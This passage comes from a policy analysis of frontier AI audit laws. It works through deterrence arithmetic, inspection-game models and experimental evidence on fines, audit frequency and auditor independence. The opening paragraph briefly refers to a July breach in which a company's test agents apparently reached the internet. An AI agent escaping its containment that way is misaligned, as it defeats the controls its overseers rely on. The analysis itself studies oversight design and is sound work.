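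Under this rule, the laboratory with $9 billion in spending and no sales would have to be audited. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would only have to file a notice, unless tests of the model gave the regulator a reason to contact it. OpenAI would have had to file a notice when it began training its unreleased model and, if it was using the model extensively, undergo a limited audit before release. That audit might not have prevented the July breach, but it would have given the auditor a reason to ask how the company kept its test agents off the internet.

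## Setting penalties to match the chance of being caught

An audit requirement gives a developer a reason to comply only if it loses something from a bad report. How large that loss must be depends on how likely the auditor is to find and report a violation. A fine that would deter a company certain to be caught may be a minor business expense for one that probably won't be.

### The deterrence condition

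Economists usually approach this problem with a method from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way, and he used no special theory of the criminal mind.

Suppose a developer earns Y if it complies. A violation, such as releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised, brings in an extra gain g. With probability p, the auditor reports the violation and the developer pays a penalty F. On average, a developer that violates ends up with Y + g − p × F. This is more than Y only if g is larger than p × F, so a developer that weighs nothing but money complies when

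p × F ≥ g.

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the research since Becker, uses the same condition. The condition leaves out conscience, and many people at AI companies do care about safety. It is still a useful test, because the law matters most for a developer that is tempted to cut corners.

The chance of being caught is p = a × q × (1 − k), where a is coverage, q is the chance that an honest auditor finds a violation within the audit's scope (the detection rate), and k is the chance that the auditor is compromised and won't report it. If a is 1, q is 0.5 and k is 0.4, then p is 0.3. If the violation is worth $20 million to the developer, the penalty must be at least $20 million ÷ 0.3, or about $67 million. If the auditor is certain to be honest, p rises to 0.5 and $40 million is enough. These inputs are chosen for easy arithmetic and are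 not estimates for any real company.

Because the terms multiply, a 10% increase in a, q or 1 − k does the same work as a 10% increase in F.

| Case | a | q | k | p | Smallest penalty that deters a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | $67 million |
| Honest auditor | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | $40 million |
| More thorough auditor | 1 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.45 | $44 million |
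| Honest and more thorough | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | $27 million |
| Half of violations fall outside any audit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 | $133 million |

The calculation optimistically assumes that every reported violation leads to a penalty. A government lawyer first has to read the report, decide to sue and win. Polinsky and Shavell therefore also divide the fine by the chance that a reported violation leads to a penalty. If the state obtained a penalty in half of the reported cases, the $67 million fine would become $133 million. The chance of a penalty depends partly on how many officials can sue. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can, while the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would also allow suits by state attorneys general who have opted in to receive certain reports.

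### What the existing penalties would deter

Multiplying a law's maximum penalty by p, the chance of being caught, gives the largest gain the law can deter. At p = 0.3, Illinois's $1 million cap for a first violation deters gains of up to $0.3 million, and its $3 million cap for repeat violations deters gains of up to $0.9 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), New York's RAISE Act has the same two caps, California's law has a $1 million maximum, and in Illinois the penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to the cap.

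A prosecutor might try to get around the cap by counting each broken promise as a separate violation. To reach $67 million in Illinois, the Attorney General would have to prove 23 violations, one at $1 million and 22 at $3 million, and persuade the court to impose the maximum for each.

The FRONTIER Act allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A violation that lasted 180 days could cost $180 million, which is enough to deter gains of up to $54 million. Deterring the assumed gain of $20 million would take 67 days. But a court would have to decide what "continues" means. If a developer skips a promised test before a release, the violation might end on release day or last until someone runs the test. If it ends on release day, the maximum is $1 million, the same as for a first violation in Illinois.

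The bill also lists no fine for having inadequate safeguards. Its daily fines apply when a very large developer fails to retain a licensed verification organization (IVO), denies it access or doesn't respond to its report. The developer must respond to any correction the IVO recommends, but the section doesn't expressly require it to accept the recommendation. A developer with a poor adequacy assessment might therefore not be fined unless it has also broken its own framework or the minimum rules that the Under Secretary would write for frameworks.

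The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is far larger. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, enough to deter gains of up to $360 million at the same p. The comparison is rough, because the AI Act does not require annual audits and the real chance of being caught could be quite different.

A gain of $20 million is probably low for a large developer. Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual revenue has a new model that will raise its revenue by 5%. Each day of earlier release then brings in about $5.5 million before costs, and releasing three weeks early brings in about $115 million. Deterring that would take a penalty of roughly $380 million. The last column of the table shows the longest head start each penalty could deter on these assumptions.

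| Penalty | Maximum | Largest gain deterred at p = 0.3 | Equivalent head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $0.3 million | About 1 hour |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $0.9 million | About 4 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, 180 days | $180 million | $54 million | About 10 days |
| EU, 3% of $40 billion | $1.2 billion | $360 million | About 66 days |

The 5% figure is a guess, but it would have to be far off to change the conclusion about Illinois. A developer with $500 million in revenue, just at the Illinois threshold, would earn about $68,000 a day from the same 5% increase, so $0.9 million deters a head start of about 13 days. A flat cap therefore restrains the smallest covered developers most and the largest hardly at all. Tying the maximum to revenue, as the EU does, would fix this.

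Corporate fines have long been low. Polinsky and Shavell describe fines for corporate health and safety violations as often minuscule relative to corporate assets. They also cite an older study in which corporations' monetary sanctions averaged 33% of the harm the corporations had caused, although that figure left out civil penalties and private lawsuits.

### Why a huge fine with rare audits is not enough

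If only the product p × F matters, a government could audit rarely and set very large fines. Suppose it audits each developer in one randomly chosen year out of ten. Coverage falls to 0.1 and p to 0.03, so a $667 million penalty deters as much as a $67 million penalty did with annual audits. Polinsky and Shavell show that, in the simplest model, this is always the better policy, because whenever the fine is below the offender's total wealth, the state can raise it, cut enforcement and save money without changing anyone's behaviour.

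Auditing frontier AI developers less often saves little money. If an audit costs $3 million, which is also an assumption, auditing one year in ten instead of every year saves an average of $2.7 million per developer per year. The argument for rare checks and large fines is stronger where the state must police millions of drivers or taxpayers. Very large fines also have drawbacks.

**Limited assets.** A company can't pay more than it has, so raising the fine beyond that adds no deterrence. Some AI developers have high revenue but even higher costs, and in a crisis they may be able to pay much less than their valuations suggest. The problem is worse if the fine has to match the harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. The state can fine the owner $10 million if the tank ruptures or $1 million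 for using it at all. Both fines deter equally well if detection is certain, but the owner is more likely to be able to pay $1 million.

The same reasoning favours penalties for breaking safety rules over penalties for disasters. Suppose that skipping a safeguard adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $50 billion. A penalty that applied only after the catastrophe would have to be at least $50 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. The expected harm from skipping the safeguard is $500 million, and dividing that by the chance of being caught (p = 0.3) gives a penalty of about $1.7 billion. A developer with $40 billion in revenue could probably pay that. The US laws penalise breaking the rule even if no harm has occurred, but their caps are far below $1.7 billion.

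Lawmakers usually add prison terms when fines can't go high enough. The House bill allows up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an emergency order, but no prison term for breaking a safety framework.

**Reluctant courts.** Becker mentions that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe, and Polinsky and Shavell raise the same possibility. A higher F would then not necessarily deter more. If judges imposed a $67 million fine in every proven case but a $667 million fine in only one case in ten, the larger fine would deter no more than the smaller one. A judge who sees that a developer missed one step in a long framework might well look for a reason to find that the developer had "substantially complied".

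**Honest mistakes.** An auditor can miss a violation or report one that didn't happen. Polinsky and Shavell show that both errors weaken deterrence. False reports do so because a developer that may have to pay anyway has less to lose by breaking the rule. To allow for this, the penalty is based on how much breaking the rule raises the chance of paying. If a violator has a 30% chance of paying and a compliant developer has a 5% chance, the difference is 25 percentage points, and the penalty needed to deter a $20 million gain rises from $67 million to $80 million. A compliant developer would still face an average of $4 million a year in undeserved fines.

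Polinsky and Shavell add that people often respond to possible error by taking more care than the rule requires. The extra care may be welcome in AI safety, but higher fines also give a developer more reason to promise little in its framework, unless a regulator sets minimum contents for the framework, as the federal bill proposes.

A larger fine also gives developers a reason to spend more on concealing violations. Suppose a developer that has broken the rules can halve its chance of being caught, from 0.3 to 0.15. Doing so reduces its expected fine by about $10 million if the penalty is $67 million, and by about $100 million if the penalty is $667 million. Concealment could be as simple as leaving a test result out of the log.

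One response is to penalize obstructing an auditor at least as heavily as the violation the auditor might have found. The House bill roughly does this by applying the same penalty of $1 million a day to both. Information from outside sources, such as employees, also helps because the developer can't edit it.

If every breach carries the maximum penalty, a developer that has already skipped one test has little to lose by skipping the rest. Worse violations should therefore bring larger penalties, a principle economists call marginal deterrence. An annual audit makes this easier to arrange because the same visit can uncover both a late report and stolen model weights. According to Polinsky and Shavell, when one enforcement effort covers many kinds of violation, the state should make detection likely enough to deter the worst of them and can then set lower fines for the others. Illinois can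 vary the fine with severity, but a range of zero to $1 million leaves little room to distinguish a paperwork error from a reckless release.

### Evidence on certainty and severity

Research broadly supports the theory. *Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on deterrence, notes that studies of ordinary crime and of regulatory compliance both find fewer violations when punishment becomes more likely or more severe. The evidence is less clear on which matters more.

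Becker reports a common view among judges that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. He also cites two studies that compared US states on seven serious crimes, including murder, robbery and car theft. A higher probability of conviction and a harsher punishment both reduced offences, and the probability usually had the larger effect. In Becker's model, this implies that the offenders liked taking risks. Offenders who disliked risk would respond more to a percentage increase in the fine than to the same percentage increase in the probability of conviction, and those who were indifferent to risk would respond equally to both.

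Companies probably do not behave like car thieves. However, if the fine is already close to everything a company owns, raising the chance of being caught deters it more than raising the fine, even if it cares only about money. Because the company cannot pay more than it owns, doubling the fine adds almost nothing to its expected loss, while doubling the chance of being caught doubles that loss.

Studies of pollution are a closer comparison, because they involve companies, regulators and technical rules. *The Impact of Fines, Enforcement Actions, and Inspections on Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2002) statistically compares fines, milder enforcement actions and inspections as ways of limiting conventional water pollutants from the pulp and paper industry. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated that one additional fine reduces the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in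 the following year, for example from 9% of plants to about 3%. A fine had more effect than an inspection, and they did not detect any effect from non-monetary sanctions.

Most of the plants in a state had not paid the fine, and the legal maximum they faced had not changed. Shimshack and Ward attribute the result to the regulator's reputation. When a regulator fines one plant, managers elsewhere seem to conclude that the regulator is serious and that they could be next, so they raise their estimate of p × F in the deterrence condition. This suggests that a penalty nobody has paid may deter less than its size implies, because developers respond to how likely they think a penalty is.

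The estimate is large and warrants some caution. It comes from regulators' ordinary decisions, not an experiment, so other changes in the same states could explain part of the fall. Regulating water pollution also differs from auditing AI. Officials can measure pollutants against numerical limits, while a frontier auditor may have to decide whether a developer kept a vaguely worded promise. With only a few frontier developers, years could pass without a fine for the others to learn from. If Illinois does find a clear violation early on, suing over it may be worth much more than the $1 million it could collect.

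Fines can also influence companies that already comply. Shimshack and Ward (2008) found that more enforcement through fines significantly reduced discharges even in an industry where most plants met their limits. The plants may have kept a safety margin in case they exceeded their limits by accident, a response to error that Polinsky and Shavell describe. A developer could similarly stop a release well before a risk score reached its own threshold.

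In testimony to Congress, Shimshack (2019) said that both inspections and fines improve performance at facilities the regulator did not target. He said that there is much less research on voluntary programmes, cooperative arrangements and information disclosure, and that its results are more mixed. California's disclosure law and the White House Accord both rely on these less-studied tools.

### Reputation, injunctions and liability

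A developer can lose much more than the fine. In the condition p × F ≥ g, F can include any other loss that follows from the auditor's report. With Illinois's $3 million fine, those other losses would have to total about $64 million to deter a developer from seeking the assumed $20 million gain.

Damage to a company's reputation could supply them. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would lose $400 million if a published violation reduced its sales by 1% for a year. But customers punish a company most reliably when they are at risk themselves. Someone who uses a model to write software has little reason to switch because the developer skipped a biological weapons test. Large corporate and government customers may be more demanding, but they will also be reading a redacted report, and a company can easily present a finding of "substantial compliance" with several deviations as good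 news.

**Court orders** can take away the gain from a violation. The House bill would let the Attorney General seek an injunction requiring a developer to comply. If the judge stops a release until the developer finishes its tests, the developer loses the head start it would have gained by releasing early. But an injunction does little about a violation that the developer has already profited from and corrected.

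**Loss of permission to deploy** is probably the strongest threat in the bill. The Secretary of Commerce can issue emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders can last up to 45 days, and final orders up to 90 days, with the option to renew. Ignoring an order can cost $10 million a day. For the model that brings in $5.5 million a day, a 135-day suspension would mean about $740 million in lost revenue. Even if only one reported violation in ten led to such a suspension, the expected loss at p = 0.3 would be about $22 million, slightly more than the assumed gain.

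Most violations would not come near that standard, though. A developer can break a promise about testing without creating an imminent danger, and a Secretary may hesitate to shut down a product that many businesses depend on. A regulator with milder options, such as delaying one feature or limiting the number of users, could act more often, so its threats would be more believable.

The bill also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee. This requirement resembles a licence but is much weaker. The specific penalty for violating it is $10,000 a day. A full year of penalties would total $3.65 million, less than the model in the example earns in a day. The rule would have little force against a large company unless a court also issued an injunction.

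**Liability** to victims, unlike every other sanction, doesn't depend on an auditor finding anything beforehand. Latham & Watkins note that SB 315 gives private citizens no right to sue under the act, but people harmed by a model may still have claims under ordinary injury law. The federal bill would leave generally applicable state laws in place, and it would shield licensed IVOs, but not developers, from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Both texts require the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, and that report could become important evidence that the company knew about a weakness.

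If a violation adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 billion in damage and the developer would have to pay all of it, the expected cost is $10 million, half of the assumed gain. The real figure is likely to be lower because, as with a fine, the developer can't pay more than its assets, and insurance may cover part of the bill. Polinsky and Shavell also note that private lawsuits work best when victims know who injured them. The victims of an engineered pathogen may never learn that its makers used an AI model, let alone which company trained it.

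## Why higher fines may not reduce violations

The condition p × F ≥ g treats the chance of being caught as fixed, which is reasonable if the law sets the audit schedule. But an agency that decides each year whether to audit a developer may respond to the fine too, because audits cost money. If a larger fine leads more developers to comply, the agency finds fewer violations and has less reason to pay for audits. As audits become less frequent, breaking the rules becomes attractive again. In the simplest model, which game theorists call the inspection game, these two effects cancel exactly, so doubling the fine leaves the violation rate unchanged.

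### The inspection game

A developer chooses whether to violate a rule, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. Neither sees the other's choice first, and the inspector can't commit in advance. An inspection costs the inspector c. If it leads to a reported violation, the developer pays a fine F and the inspector gains B, which might include public credit or the value the inspector places on stopping the violation.

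If a developer has broken the rule, an inspection leads to a report with probability q(1 − k), which is 0.3 under the earlier assumptions. The gain from the violation is again $20 million, and an inspection costs $3 million. The fine F is $180 million, the most that the FRONTIER Act would allow for a violation lasting 180 days, and B is $100 million. All of these values are assumptions, and B is the hardest to defend because nobody has measured it.

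| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer violates** | Developer: g − q(1 − k)F = −$34 million. Inspector: q(1 − k)B − c = $27 million | Developer: g = $20 million. Inspector: 0 |
| **Developer complies** | Developer: 0. Inspector: −c = −$3 million | Both: 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the developer complies. The inspector would then rather save the $3 million that an inspection costs, but without inspections the developer violates, and the inspector wants to inspect again. A goalkeeper and a penalty taker have the same problem, since each is worse off if the other can predict which side they will choose. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

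The derivation below follows *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) but adds the possibility that an inspection fails.

1. Call the inspection rate y. A developer that violates earns g − y × q(1 − k)F on average, and one that complies earns nothing extra.
2. If the first amount is above zero, the developer always violates. If it is below zero, the developer never does. The developer is willing to mix only if the amount is exactly zero, so y = g / (q(1 − k)F). Here that is 20 ÷ 54, or 37%.
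3. Call the violation rate x. An inspector that inspects earns x × q(1 − k)B − c on average, and one that doesn't earns nothing.
4. The inspector is willing to mix only if these are equal, so x = c / (q(1 − k)B). Here that is 3 ÷ 30, or 10%.

The fine appears only in the formula for the inspection rate. The formula for the violation rate includes the inspector's costs and benefits but not the developer's.

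| Case | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions, F = $180 million | 37% | 10% |
| Fine doubled to $360 million | 18.5% | 10% |
| No compromised auditors (k = 0), F = $180 million | 22% | 6% |
| Inspections at half the cost, F = $180 million | 37% | 5% |
| Fine cut to $60 million | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the fine saves money because, with ten developers, the agency would carry out about 1.9 inspections a year instead of 3.7. But the chance of being caught falls from 11% to 5.6%, so a developer's expected fine for a violation stays at $20 million. Slightly more violations therefore go unreported. Removing compromised auditors, by contrast, makes each inspection more productive, so inspecting is worthwhile even when violations are rarer.

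The result does not apply if F is below the $67 million minimum calculated earlier, because the developer then violates even when an inspection is certain (last row). In this model, raising Illinois's $3 million maximum to $10 million would have no effect, but raising it to $70 million would reduce violations from 100% to 10%. The inspection game is therefore a weak argument for keeping the Illinois caps, though it gives more reason to doubt that raising an already large fine would reduce violations much.

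### Tsebelis's claim and the objections to it

In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that crime is a game between criminals and the police, and that earlier writers had left out the police's decisions. Ishikawa and Fontanari explain that he called this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", which means treating an opponent who reacts to you as a fixed risk, like the weather. Drivers make this mistake if they consider only how likely a speed trap is when the police decide where to put traps by watching how people drive. On this view, Becker's theory of deterrence works only when the chance of detection is set outside the game, a point the York economist Spengler also makes.

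The result depends on strong assumptions about the inspector, including that B does not change with the fine. Suppose instead that the agency keeps the fines it collects and cares about nothing else, so that B equals F. The violation rate is then 3 ÷ (0.3 × F), which is 5.6% at $180 million and 2.8% at $360 million. Higher fines do reduce violations in this case, although an agency that depends on fines for its budget has some reason to want violations to continue.

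B can also change even if the agency keeps none of the money. Officials may take a violation more seriously when the legislature has set a large penalty for it. But a developer that faces a $360 million fine will fight harder in court than one that faces $180 million. If the extra litigation reduces the value of a report from $100 million to $80 million, the violation rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. Pradiptyo (2007) took this approach to the original game in *Does Punishment Matter?*, splitting its payoffs into parts and rebuilding them from empirical findings. In the rebuilt game, more severe punishment may affect offending after all.

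The model also implies that a government that wants fewer violations should change the inspector's incentives. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) states the general rule that when both sides try to outsmart each other, a player's incentives affect only the other player's behaviour. But that advice is disputed too, as in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi 2004).

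A more basic objection is that many regulators can move first, by announcing an inspection rate and keeping to it. The game assumes they can't, and dropping that assumption changes the result more than any adjustment to B.

### What people do in experiments

Some field studies find that harsher punishment reduces crime and others find no effect, so field evidence doesn't settle the dispute. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports a laboratory test of the game at the University of Leipzig, in which 196 people made a total of 5,880 decisions.

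Participants first earned money by answering quiz questions. The experimenters then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors for 30 rounds. In each round, a potential thief could steal from another participant, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one potential thief and received 10 points for catching a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in the mild condition and 25 in the severe one. The mild condition came first in one experiment and second in the other, so that the researchers could separate the effect of punishment from that of practice.

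The theory predicts that the theft rate will be 5 ÷ 10, or 50%, in both conditions, and that the inspection rate will drop from 83% under mild punishment to 20% under severe punishment. But severe punishment reduced both rates, and it had a stronger effect on theft than on inspection. Inspectors did cut back, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but by much less than predicted. Because they still inspected more often than the theory predicts, stealing had a poor payoff and the thieves did less of it.

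Rauhut and Junker conclude from computer simulations that people learn imperfectly from what others do and make partly random decisions. In their view, punishment deters because people are not fully rational, which reverses the usual argument. It is hard to say how far this applies to AI companies. A developer with a large legal department may estimate the odds better than a laboratory volunteer. However, the volunteers had 30 rounds of practice, while a new state agency will have almost no experience when it makes its first few decisions about a handful of companies.

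In a more recent experiment, inspectors did the opposite of what the game predicts. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, and higher chances cost more. Depending on the version, a third participant, the person who chose the detection rate, or a random draw set the sanction, which could range from 100 to 1,900 points.

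Enforcers picked higher detection rates at higher sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction, but detection rates did not vary with the sanction when the computer drew it at random. Friehe and colleagues suggest that enforcers may infer from a high sanction what the person who set it cares about. The potential takers saw the sanction but not the detection rate. Although the researchers paid them for accurate guesses, on average they expected about the same chance of detection whatever the sanction.

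The experiment isn't a strict test of Tsebelis's game, because enforcers paid for monitoring whether or not anyone took the money, and the recovered points went to a charity. It is still relevant when a legislature raises a maximum penalty. The agency may respond by enforcing the rule more actively, but developers probably won't expect this unless they see audits or fines. This fits Shimshack and Ward's finding that an actual fine against one paper mill improved compliance at others.

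Ishikawa and Fontanari offer a different reason to doubt the paradox. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copy others who are doing better instead of calculating their best choice. In a very large population, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium that Tsebelis described. In a small one, chance eventually leads to everyone obeying or everyone offending. Very large penalties make it more likely that everyone obeys, but so do penalties barely larger than the gain from crime. Penalties in between are the most likely to end with everyone offending.

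They also find that the penalty stops mattering when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens. The outcome then depends on whether crime starts above or below the rate above which inspecting is worthwhile, which is 10% in the example above. If it starts below, idle inspectors do better and the others copy them. Inspection can then die out, leaving nothing to stop crime from spreading. These results come from simulations of imitation in a population, not from data, and they apply loosely at best to a few AI developers facing one agency. But the last result describes a plausible danger, which is that a regulator stops inspecting because it has seen few problems for a few years.

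### Committing to an audit rate

In the inspection game, the inspector would do better if it could commit to an inspection rate in advance. At a fine of $180 million, the developer is indifferent between complying and violating when the inspection rate is 37%. If the inspector could commit to a rate of 38%, the expected fine for a violation would be about $20.5 million, slightly more than the developer would gain from it. The violation rate would fall from 10% to zero, and the inspector would spend about $30,000 more per developer per year on inspections.

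Game theorists call it inspector leadership when an inspector announces a strategy and commits to it (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a version for an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, as in monitoring a site for theft of nuclear material. The inspector uses the same random schedule with or without commitment, but commitment changes the inspected party's behavior from sometimes violating to obeying the law for as long as any inspections remain. This may also be more realistic than a party that constantly randomizes between violating and complying, because inspected parties choose to behave legally in the vast majority of cases, according to *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on verification.

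Higher fines deter more when the inspection rate is fixed, because the agency can't respond by auditing less. If an audit is guaranteed every year, doubling the fine to $360 million doubles the largest gain it deters, from $54 million to $108 million. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model of people who may misreport their circumstances to claim benefits. If the authority commits in advance to its audit probabilities, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can only help it, even when the claimants coordinate on the outcome that is worst for the authority.

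A promise to inspect is hard to keep, though. If the developer believes the promise and complies, the inspection will find nothing, so the agency would rather skip it and save the $3 million. A new administration or a budget cut could give it an excuse to do so. A statute requiring the inspection solves this by taking the decision away from the agency.

It would be better for the statute to require an audit every year than to set a 38% chance of one. If an agency skips a developer for two years, it is hard to tell whether the agency broke the 38% rule or skipped the developer by chance. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, gives this as one reason regulators often can't commit, since courts find it hard to verify that someone has broken a promise to act at random. A 38% rate also leaves almost no margin. If the violation were worth $25 million instead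 of $20 million, the developer would violate every time.

A legislature could also borrow an idea from Ahmadzadeh's model, though its results don't apply directly because it concerns a regulator that sets pollution standards and can't use fines. He shows that a regulator unable to promise inspections can make them credible by committing to a fallback it dislikes. If it skips a required inspection, it must impose a standard so strict that the firm walks away, and then the regulator gets nothing either. A comparable rule in an AI law might bar a developer from releasing new models until it has filed its latest audit report. The developer, and any official who wanted the release to go ahead, would then have a reason to make sure the audit happened.

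### A model of AI audits in which the auditor collects the fines

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI rule already in force in some countries, the duty to delete a person's data on request. Deleting a record from a database doesn't remove its influence on a model trained on it. Companies can reduce that influence by "unlearning", but this makes the model somewhat less accurate, so they are tempted to do it badly.

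In the model, the company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run. Each test costs the same amount and may miss poor unlearning. If the company fails any test, it is fined and ordered to do the unlearning properly. The auditor values both better compliance and the revenue from fines, minus the cost of the tests.

Higher fines do improve compliance here, unlike in Tsebelis's game, probably largely because the auditor's gain from a violation rises with the fine, as in the example where B equals F. In the simulations, which are based on a small program for recognising handwritten digits, compliance improves sharply until the fine is about twice the cost of one test, then levels off. That ratio has no obvious meaning for a frontier developer, but the levelling off is consistent with the earlier conclusion that a fine has most of its effect before it becomes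 very large.

Lin and colleagues also compare keeping the number of tests secret with announcing it beforehand. Announcing it always leaves the auditor better off by its own standards. But if the auditor cares enough about money relative to compliance, it commits to fewer tests than it would run in secret, and the company unlearns less thoroughly. Committing in advance therefore helps the public only if whoever sets the audit rate is trying to prevent violations. This is a reason for a legislature to set the rate itself instead of asking auditors to publish one.

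### What a statute can and cannot fix

SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act contain the kind of commitment the theory recommends, unlike the White House Accord. They require audits regardless of how well a developer has behaved, and anyone can check whether the developer has published a report.

However, both texts leave some enforcement decisions open. The Illinois Attorney General still decides whether to sue over a reported violation, and a lawsuit costs money, as an inspection does. If developers expect the office to sue only when it has time, part of the original game still applies.

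The auditor's effort is harder to set by law. A statute can require access to records and a minimum number of interviews, but it can't easily require an auditor to follow up a suspicious answer. Suppose an honest auditor audits a developer every year but can choose how hard to work. A thorough audit finds a violation half the time, while a cursory one finds it one time in ten and costs the auditor $2 million less. If the fine is $180 million, the expected fine under a cursory audit is $18 million, which is not quite enough to deter a violation that gains the developer $20 million.

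The inspection game then repeats, with the auditor choosing how thorough an audit to do. A thorough audit raises the chance of finding a violation by 0.4. If the auditor gains $100 million from reporting one, the extra $2 million of work pays for itself when the violation rate is 2 ÷ (0.4 × 100), or 5%. The rate stays at 5% whether the fine is $60 million or $180 million, because the auditor does fewer thorough audits as the fine rises. Above $200 million, the fine deters the developer even if the audit is cursory. If the law ensured that the weakest permitted audit found a violation one time in five, the fine would need to be only $100 million. Minimum standards for audit work can therefore partly substitute for a larger fine.

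The example also assumes that the auditor gains a great deal from reporting a violation. That might be true of a public agency that cares about preventing disasters. If the gain were less than $5 million, the thorough audit would never be worth its extra cost to the auditor, even if it knew the developer always broke the rules. For a private firm that the developer has hired, the gain could be negative, because the firm may lose the client after a bad report.

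## How payment by the developer distorts an audit

Fear of losing the client is only one of the pressures on an auditor that the developer pays. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act ban mutual financial interests and fees that depend on the audit's results. Both bans are worth having, but they leave most of the developer's influence in place.

### How an auditor comes to depend on the developer

The developer's simplest source of influence over its auditor is its power to hire a different one next year. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, according to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. An auditor that knows this has a reason to soften its findings, even if the developer never makes a threat. Big companies can pay their audit firms tens of millions of dollars a year, as POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie*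 points out, and those payments might continue indefinitely if the auditor isn't replaced. A fixed fee does not remove the incentive. An auditor with a $3 million fee collects it for this year's audit whatever it finds, but may still lose the $3 million for next year's.

An audit firm can also earn money by selling the AI developer it audits security consulting, staff training or help with writing the framework that the audit covers. Moore and colleagues report that by 1999, services other than auditing made up 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profits. A ban on result-dependent fees should stop a developer from promising a consulting contract in return for a clean report, but it won't stop the auditor from hoping for one.

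Developers can also look for a lenient auditor before the audit starts. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) describes this problem in the food industry, where auditors have a reason to be less rigorous because they compete for suppliers who want the cheapest certificate they can get. Shopping around can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose four honest auditors each have a 30% chance of judging that a developer kept a vague promise in its framework. If their judgements are independent, a developer that sounds out all four has a 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, chance of finding at least one who judges the promise kept.

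Even if the developer can't influence the auditor's judgement, it may control what the auditor sees. It negotiates the contract, and SB 315 lets it restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who has to rely on memory of a test log will struggle to check a suspicion later, or to defend a finding that the developer disputes. In the formula for the chance of being caught, a narrow scope lowers a and poor access lowers q, even if k is zero.

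Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight* that companies can use a nondisclosure agreement to hide unwelcome findings after an audit. They cite the consulting firm ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, as an example of how a company that controls publication can manipulate the work of consultants it has hired. The publication duty in SB 315 reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the developer does the redacting.

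Moore and colleagues note that auditors at all levels often take jobs with their clients, and someone who hopes to work for a company is unlikely to want to embarrass it. The problem could be worse in AI, because developers want to hire the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them. Someone who leaves a developer to join an auditor may keep shares in the developer. The rule against mutual financial interests covers shares that the audit firm owns, but a regulator would need to make sure that it also covers the individuals on the audit team.

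### Bias without dishonesty

Some of these pressures affect even auditors who mean to be honest. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that they were working for the company whose accounts they were judging, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

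The gap is modest and the cases were hypothetical. But nobody's income depended on the answers, and the auditors had reason to watch for bias. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron and shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

A second experiment is relevant to the ban on result-dependent fees. The researchers put 112 people, who were not professional auditors, into groups of four to negotiate the sale of a fictional company. Each buyer and each seller had an agent. Some agents earned a fixed $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some relied on the buyer or seller to reward them afterwards. Every agent also gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to the $14 million that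 a panel of experts had settled on. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The form of payment made no statistically significant difference to the estimates. Buyers' agents gave estimates averaging $4.2 million below the experts' figure, but believed that their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.13 million.

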